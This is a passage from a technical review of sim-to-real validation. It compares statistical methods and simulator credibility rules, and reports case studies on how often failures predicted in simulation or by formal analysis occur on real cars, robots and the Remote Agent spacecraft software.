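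Running more simulations eventually stops helping, because the correction still comes from only 60 pairs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same method to fine manipulation tasks and builds the simulated copy of each scene from Gaussian splats.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a related technique called control variates, in which the weight of the simulations depends on how well they predict the real results. With n pairs, k additional simulations and a correlation of r, the variance of the estimate is

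(variance of a single real trial / n) × (1 − r² · k/(k + n))

With unlimited simulations, a correlation of 0.3 would let 91 paired trials replace 100 real trials without simulation. At 0.6 the number falls to 64, and at 0.9 to 19. A simulator therefore saves much testing only if it predicts individual outcomes well. Training a program to predict the real result from the simulated one and from features of the situation, as Luo and colleagues do, can raise the correlation, but the pairs used for training are no longer available for the estimate.

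#### Betting on real outcomes

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, do not need pairs. They consider every possible failure rate m and bet against each with imaginary money, starting from 1. Before each real trial, a collection of simulators determines the stake λ. After the trial, the money changes to

new amount = old amount × (1 + λ(y − m))

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If m is the true rate, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore exclude any m for which the amount reaches 20, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence interval.

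In a test of a 50% failure rate, for example, a stake of −1 multiplies the money by 1.5 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure. Eight successes in a row multiply it by 25.6, which is enough to exclude 50%. If the simulators predict very few failures, that may justify a stake of −1.6, which needs only six successes. A bad simulator leads to losing bets, so the interval shrinks more slowly but remains valid. The team can check the result after every trial and stop at any time. In their experiments, the intervals were about 52% narrower on average than those of other methods, and 32% narrower with at most 30 real trials.

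Chen and Weng also describe a method by Vincent and colleagues that starts from an assumed limit on the gap between simulation and hardware. The approaches differ in their requirements and in what happens if the simulator is poor.

| Method | Needs paired trials | Effect of a poor simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed limit on the gap | no | interval can be wrong if the gap exceeds the limit |
| Prediction-powered inference | yes | little or no saving |
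| Control variates | yes | little or no saving; interval may be too narrow when trials are few |
| Betting | no | slower progress |

All four need real trials or a trustworthy limit on how much the simulation differs from the machine's operating conditions. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) instead evaluates a new controller using records of an older, safe one. It gives more weight to recorded actions that the new controller would be more likely to take, and simulator quality doesn't affect the safety guarantee. But a cautious older controller seldom enters dangerous situations, so its records may contain little evidence about how the new one would act in them.

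An average failure rate can also hide a reproducible failure. A robot that fails in 1% of all trials may fail every time from one starting state. Luo and colleagues stress that engineers must test known failure modes separately. To apply these methods to a counterexample, a team can sample trials from small variations of it and estimate the failure rate across them.

### What authorities require of a simulator

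A simulator can be accurate enough for one test and not for another. In *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021) note that a simple model of a car's motion suffices for some tests, while others need a more complex one. They therefore call a simulation "sufficiently valid" only for a stated purpose. They also report that experts still commonly judge validity by comparing graphs of simulated and measured data by eye, a method that seldom gives objective evidence for a safety case.

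Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the EU's rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its Annex III lists five properties for assessing the credibility of simulation tools: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. The manufacturer must document the tool's assumptions and limits, the origin of its data and the experience of the people who use it. The manufacturer must also check the code and the numerical calculations, test how sensitive the results are to the inputs, and compare simulated results with physical tests.

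The United Nations guidelines for validating automated driving systems contain much the same framework. They preceded a binding regulation that WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, had planned to adopt in June 2026.

The EU annex requires the manufacturer to define how closely the results must agree and to justify the choice, so no single value of ε applies to every simulator. The manufacturer must also estimate the uncertainty in the simulated results and add suitable safety margins. In the simplest case, the margin applies the transfer condition directly. If the simulator can misstate a distance by 0.5 m, a simulated run should count as safe only if it clears the limit by more than 0.5 m.

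## How often predicted failures appear on hardware

Few teams have tested a physical machine both in some of the situations where failure was predicted and in situations that looked safe in the analysis or the simulator. A team has to do both, and count the failures in each group, to measure how often predicted failures occur on hardware.

### A self-driving car and a pedestrian dummy

The best-known counts for a full-size car come from Fremont and colleagues. They tested Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from January 2019, so the results are weak evidence about current self-driving cars. The software ran on a Lincoln MKZ fitted with a lidar and three cameras. The team used lidar scans and photographs to build a digital copy of part of the test site, GoMentum Station in California, and loaded it into the LGSVL driving simulator.

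In the test scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road at 1 m/s, hesitates partway and then walks on. Each test case sets how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). The specification requires the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 m from the centre of the pedestrian. The car's centre is 2.1 m from its front bumper but only 0.95 m from its side, so a pedestrian beside the car can be closer than the specification allows and still be over a metre from the car.

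The team simulated 1,294 randomly drawn test cases, and about 2% violated the formal specification used to identify failures. The team also defined the scenario in a formal language, but found the failures by sampling, without a solver or a proof.

With so few failures, seven cases picked at random for the track would have had only a 13% chance of including at least one. The team instead chose two cases that had failed in simulation (F1 and F2), three that were safe but close to failing ones (M1 to M3), and two with only safe cases around them (S1 and S2). They left out another group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian sets off late, because the track equipment could not easily stage them.

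On the track, a motor pulled a dummy across the road on a low platform. The platform could not start automatically at a set time or distance, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. Each run took about two and a half hours of labour, including set-up. The table shows the robustness value ρ, in metres, for all 23 runs.

| Case | ρ in simulation | ρ on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
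| F1 | −0.27 | −0.44 (collision), −0.26, 1.52, 3.69 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | −0.59 | −0.06, 0.74, −0.92, −0.26 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 1.55 | 4.70, 5.39 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 2.28 | 0.90, 5.51, 11.88, 5.55, 5.98 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 3.35 | −0.56, 3.86, 3.23 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 2.95 | 0.29, 6.00, 5.35 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 3.45 | 3.86, 6.50 | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs of F1 and F2 were unsafe, and 14 of the 15 other runs were safe. The paper reports these results as 62.5% of unsafe and 93.3% of safe test cases, but the percentages are shares of runs, and the eight runs come from only two cases. If all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 31 to 86% and 70 to 99%. But repeated runs of one case share the same timings, car and intersection, so they are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

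The evidence looks weaker when counted by case instead of by run. Three of the seven cases, including both predicted failures, produced an unsafe run. If the simulation had no predictive value, both predicted failures would still be among those three by chance one time in seven.

#### The size of the simulation's error

The simulated failures were small compared with the difference between simulator and track. In simulation, F1 and F2 fell short of the 2.5 m limit by only 0.27 and 0.59 m, but in 12 of the 23 runs, the smallest distance between car and dummy differed from its simulated value by at least 2.4 m. Under the transfer condition from the previous section, neither F1 nor F2 guaranteed a real failure. In 17 of the 23 runs, the real car stayed further from the dummy than the simulated car had.

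The one unsafe run outside F1 and F2 came from M3, which had the second-largest simulated ρ of the seven cases. The team had classed M3 as marginal because its timings were close to those of failing cases. A single run proves little, but it suggests that engineers choosing what to test should consider the results of cases with similar timings as well as each case's own ρ.

Some of the difference came from staging errors, such as starting the dummy slightly early. To remove these, the team took the dummy's actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five times. The average Skorokhod distances between the real and simulated paths were still 5.05 to 10.88, or about 9 to 40 times the margins of the simulated failures. These distances mix metres with seconds and cover the car's whole path, so they don't translate directly into an error in its distance from the pedestrian. Repeated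 simulations of the same run also differed from each other, by 1.1 to 3.7 on average. The simulator is deterministic, so this variation must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator.

The largest distance, 10.88, was for the run in which the car hit the dummy. The simulation had correctly predicted a violation, although the simulated car moved quite differently. For example, it turned more sharply than the real car, possibly because the simulator did not properly model the slight uphill slope.

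#### Causes of the unsafe runs

The team replayed the recorded data in Apollo's visualisation tool to find likely causes. In four of the six unsafe runs, the software kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In another, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Before the collision, the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The car braked at first, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy stood still, and hit it.

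The paper doesn't give causes for the simulated failures, so it's unclear whether the track failures had the same causes. On the track, F1 failed once because of perception and once because of planning, so the simulated failure is unlikely to have had the same cause as both.

### A racing car in a hallway

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) used formal analysis before testing on hardware. Their F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car, had to drive along a hallway and around a right-angled bend using only lidar. Ten times a second, a neural network with two hidden layers set the steering from the distances along 21 laser beams. The throttle was constant and gave a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. The team trained 12 of these controllers, six with the reinforcement learning algorithm DDPG and six with TD3, an improved version of it.

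They then used the tool Verisig to calculate reachable sets for the first seven seconds of driving, for all starting positions within a 20 cm wide strip in the middle of the hallway. The specification required the car to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls. Smaller starting ranges keep the reachable sets from growing too large, so the team cut the strip into slices 0.5 cm wide, or 0.2 cm or 0.1 cm where that failed. Each slice took an average of 1 to 6.5 hours, depending on the controller.

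Verisig proved 10 of the 12 controllers safe. For the other two, it reached no answer within ten hours, even with the narrowest slices. The study therefore tests ten predictions of safety and two inconclusive results, but no predicted failures.

Each controller drove the car in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one, ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. A laser beam that hits a reflective surface may not return to the sensor, and the car then receives a reading as if nothing were there. The team counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

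| Controllers | Result of the analysis | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 trained with TD3 | proved, 0.5 cm slices | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| 1 trained with DDPG | proved, 0.5 cm slices | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 3 trained with DDPG | proved, 0.2 cm slices | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| 2 trained with DDPG | no answer | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| All 12 | | 109 of 120 | 72 of 120 |

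With the surfaces covered, the ten proved controllers crashed in 10 of 100 runs and the two unproved ones in 1 of 20. Inconclusive analysis did not predict crashes in these runs. The team blame the remaining crashes on lidar faults they could not completely eliminate.

With the surfaces uncovered, the proved controllers crashed in 36% of their runs and the unproved ones in 60%. The team argues that controllers that were hard to verify also behaved less safely, which would make difficulty in proving a controller safe a useful warning. But the training algorithm explains the results at least as well. Both unproved controllers were trained with DDPG, and the four DDPG controllers that Verisig had proved safe crashed in 65% of their runs. The two unproved controllers also performed very differently from each other, with eight safe runs for one and none for the other.

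The crashes don't contradict the proofs, which assume that every laser beam returns roughly the true distance. That assumption was good for beams that were not reflected away, with over 90% of the measured distances within 5 cm of the model's. The formal model did not include reflections, so no analysis of it could have predicted these crashes.

#### Adding the fault to the simulation

After the crashes, the team looked at the recorded lidar scans and copied the fault into their simulation by removing five beams at random near the bend. They published the results for four controllers.

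| Controller | Safe in simulation with five missing beams | Safe in the real uncovered hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units per layer | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 units per layer | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 units per layer | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 units per layer | 83% | 9 of 10 |

On average, 58% of the simulated runs and 55% of the real ones were safe, and the controllers that did worst in simulation also did worst in the hallway. With ten real runs per controller, none of the differences is larger than chance could produce. But the team chose the fault after seeing the real crashes, so the simulation explains failures that had already happened. A fairer test would be to simulate the same fault, without further adjustments, for the other eight controllers, whose real results are already known.

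After finding the cause, the team tried to train a controller that could cope with missing beams, but the available algorithms did not produce one.

Curcio and colleagues also found that a guarantee could fail outside its assumptions. They used three controllers to fly a small drone around a course. Two were neural networks that had passed statistical tests in simulation, and the third had a mathematical guarantee based on a simplified, linear model of the drone. All three did about equally well in the manufacturer's detailed simulator. When the team set up a powerful fan beside the real drone, the two networks still completed the course, but the controller with the guarantee failed. They deployed only controllers that had passed a check, so this study can't show how often predicted failures occur either.

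### A timing error on a spacecraft

In May 1999, a NASA program called Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft Deep Space 1. It planned the spacecraft's activities, carried them out and diagnosed faults, and was the first AI system in operational use during a space flight. Two years earlier, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had looked for errors in part of this software, as they describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

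They used SPIN, a model checker that tries every order in which several tasks running at once can take their steps. They condensed about 3,000 lines of the program into a 500-line formal model, which took 12 person-weeks. Each search of the model took 20 seconds or less. They found five errors, all of which were also in the program itself. One only made the program do some work twice, but the other four could cause tasks to interfere with each other. The programmers said that ordinary testing would probably not have found them.

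One of the errors was in a task that checks for new events and sleeps if there are none. If an event arrives after the check but before the task sleeps, the task misses it and may never wake up. The team recommended preventing any interruption between the two steps.

Less than 24 hours into the 1999 experiment, Remote Agent stopped carrying out commands. Two tasks were each waiting for an event that only the other could produce, because of the same gap between checking and sleeping. This time the error was in a different part of the software, which programmers had written after the 1997 analysis, so nobody had checked it with SPIN. More than 300 hours of testing on a ground copy of the flight system had not triggered the error.

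The NASA group then tested whether formal analysis could have found the deadlock. They received the source code without being told where the error was. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and others built a model of those lines and found the deadlock within a weekend. The test was not entirely blind, because several members recognised the pattern from 1997.

The Remote Agent case shows that a rare error of the kind found by a model checker can occur in operation, even after long testing. It can't be used to estimate how often predicted failures appear on hardware, because the analysed code and the code that failed were different, and nobody knows how many similar errors never caused trouble. Mission staff thought the error was so unlikely to recur that they did not install the fix, which they had barely been able to test.

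Predicted timing errors in software should also be more likely than predicted car crashes to appear on the real machine. Timing errors depend on the order of steps in a program, which a formal model can represent exactly. A crash also depends on brakes, tyres and sensors, which the model can only approximate.

### Noise patterns on a small rover

Some later studies have staged many more simulated failures than the track tests did, but they found them by search alone. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) tested a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that follows a taped track using a camera and a neural network. Their program searched for patterns of up to ten small noisy circles that change the network's steering as much as possible while altering few pixels. To make the search more efficient,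 it placed the circles mostly in the parts of the image that most influenced the steering.

The team ran 600 of these patterns in the Gazebo simulator. They chose 30 that had made the simulated rover leave the track and 30 that had not, and ran each once on the real rover. After every recharge or reconnection, the rover had to complete two laps without noise before the tests continued, so a flat battery or a general fault is unlikely to explain the failures.

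They had simulated each pattern twice, and they compared both simulations with the single real run.

| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on the track | 28 | 31 |

The real rover left the track in 95% of the comparisons in which the simulated rover did, but also in 47% of those in which the simulated rover stayed on. Patterns that caused a failure sooner in simulation also tended to cause one sooner on the real rover, with a correlation of 0.62 between the two times.

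The table's 120 comparisons count each of 60 real runs twice. The rover left the track in 43 of those runs (72%), so predicting failure for every pattern would have been right 72% of the time. The simulator's 95% should be compared with that baseline.

The real track was also harder. It was U-shaped, with tighter bends than the simulated track, which was a large oval with long straights. The team used different shapes to test whether the patterns worked on more than one track. As a result, the 28 failures missed in simulation may be due to the bends, errors in the simulator, or both. Simulating the U-shaped track would separate these explanations.

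### Small cars with real and simulated sensors

The simulator can also be wrong in both directions within one study. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared a small car with its digital copy on the same indoor tracks, using two driving systems. One is a neural network that steers directly from camera images, and the other detects obstacles by lidar, plans a path around them and follows it.

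The researchers added two set-ups between pure simulation and ordinary driving. In a "vehicle-in-the-loop" test, the real car drives around the room but receives simulated sensor data. In a "mixed-reality" test, it receives its own camera images or lidar readings, with virtual obstacles added. Motion-capture cameras track the car so that the virtual objects appear in the right place. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

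| System and scenario | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, obstacles at a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
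| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

None of the five simulated failures occurred on the real car, and none of the seven real failures occurred in simulation. The camera network was trained on real images, so the simulated ones were probably too different for it to steer properly. Backgrounds that the simulator did not reproduce seem to have caused the real failures in the unfamiliar room.

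To find out why the lidar system failed in real runs, the team gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles instead of the detected ones. All eight real runs at the bend then succeeded, so late or wrong detections had caused the four real failures. The simulated lidar's detections were too timely and accurate to produce those failures.

The simulated car's movements were also wrong. On left turns, for example, its turning radius was 45% too small. But the camera network's false failures persisted in the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, which used the real car's movements, and disappeared with real sensor data. The mixed-reality results matched those of the real car in all six rows, although the lidar system left the road at slightly different places.

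The team used only two tracks and a handful of runs per row. They point out that their simulator's images are not fully realistic, which may have exaggerated the gap. An earlier study of a small car, *Mind the Gap!* (2021), also found that only some results carry over from the simulator. It suggests that the driving network's uncertainty in simulation can help predict which ones will. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports similar accounts from engineers at several companies, who think a simulator good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception.

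Mixed reality could also be useful for formally predicted failures. A team could drive a real car towards a virtual pedestrian, taking the starting state and timing from a counterexample, without putting anyone in the road or having to rebuild a dummy. Lambertenghi and colleagues propose replaying failures from simulation this way, but the method needs a tracking system and a real vehicle, so it costs much more than simulation alone.

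### Legged robots and worst-case searches

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) describes how researchers looked for ways to make ANYmal, a four-legged robot, fall over. The robot's controller, which rarely fails in normal use, came from a team that won a US government competition for robots in tunnels and caves. The researchers trained a second neural network in simulation to make the robot fall by choosing its walking commands and adding small errors to its estimate of its tilt and heading.

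With errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and in the laboratory, where the researchers stopped the test just before the robot hit the ground. With errors limited to 2°, it stayed upright in both. The match in both cases is better evidence of the simulator's accuracy than a match on the fall alone, because a simulator that exaggerated the robot's instability would probably have made it fall at 2° as well.

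The errors are also realistic in size. Motion capture showed that the robot's own estimate was sometimes off by almost 3°, even on a flat indoor floor. But ordinary errors don't follow the worst possible sequence, so the experiment doesn't show how often the robot would fall in practice. The researchers could also add pushes in simulation, but left them out of the comparison because they couldn't reproduce the forces accurately on the real robot. After they retrained the controller on such attacks, it withstood errors of up to 5° in simulation and in the laboratory.

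*RADIUM* (2024) describes a similar before-and-after test. A sampling-based search predicted the worst case for a vision-based controller, and the real machine crashed when tested in that case. After repair, the controller avoided a crash in the new worst case found by a second search. Such demonstrations confirm individual predictions, but a few selected examples don't show how often predicted failures appear on hardware.

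Some failures are too dangerous to stage at full severity. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) uses simulation to select a safe manoeuvre and then measures it on a real vehicle. The real vehicle reached at most 5.6 m/s, compared with 12.8 m/s in simulation, so it had about a fifth of the kinetic energy per kilogram. Measurements of the path's shape matched the simulation without adjustment, but turning rates matched only after an adjustment for speed. The comparison also suggested that the simulated suspension was too stiff. Tests like this can correct a simulator but can't confirm a failure that occurs only at the higher speed.

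### Comparing the transfer rates

The table covers the studies that tested a recognisable prediction on hardware more than a few times, and the Turtlebot study described earlier. For the racing car, it includes only the ten controllers that Verisig proved safe.

| Machine | Source of the prediction | Failures on hardware where predicted | Failures on hardware where none was predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
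| Self-driving car | random sampling with a formal specification | 5 of 8 runs | 1 of 15 runs |
| LeoRover | guided search | 58 of 61 comparisons | 28 of 59 comparisons |
| Small indoor car | fixed scenarios in simulation | 0 of 5 runs | 7 of 24 runs |
| F1/10 racing car | formal analysis (reachable sets) | no failures predicted | 10 of 100 runs with surfaces covered, 36 of 100 uncovered |
| Turtlebot | formal analysis (solver queries) | some, number not reported | not reported |

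None of these studies gives the share of formally predicted failures that occurred on hardware. The racing-car team used formal analysis and counted every run, but their tool found no counterexamples. The Turtlebot team had thousands of counterexamples but did not report how many they tried on the robot. In the Remote Agent work, all the errors the model checker found were present in the code, but the error that occurred in flight was in code it had not analysed.

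The rates from the other three studies can't be ranked, partly because each team chose its test cases differently. The rover left the real track in most runs anyway, so its 95% doesn't show that its simulator was better than the self-driving car's. The self-driving car's two predicted failures had very small margins, and more severe failures might have occurred more reliably.

Comparisons within a study are more reliable. The self-driving car failed about nine times as often in the cases that had failed in simulation as in the others, and the rover about twice as often. The small indoor car failed only in scenarios that had looked safe. The self-driving car's ratio depends heavily on a single unsafe run of M3. Without that run, the ratio would be infinite, and a second such run would have halved it.

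Simulation can miss many real failures even when most of the failures it predicts also occur on hardware. In the self-driving study, about 26 of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. If 62.5% of those would also fail on the track, about 16 are real failures. If 1.3% of the 1,268 cases that were safe in simulation would also fail on the track, that adds about 16 more, and the simulation would have missed half of the real failures. The 15 track runs of safe cases are too few to tell whether the true rate is above or below 1.3%.
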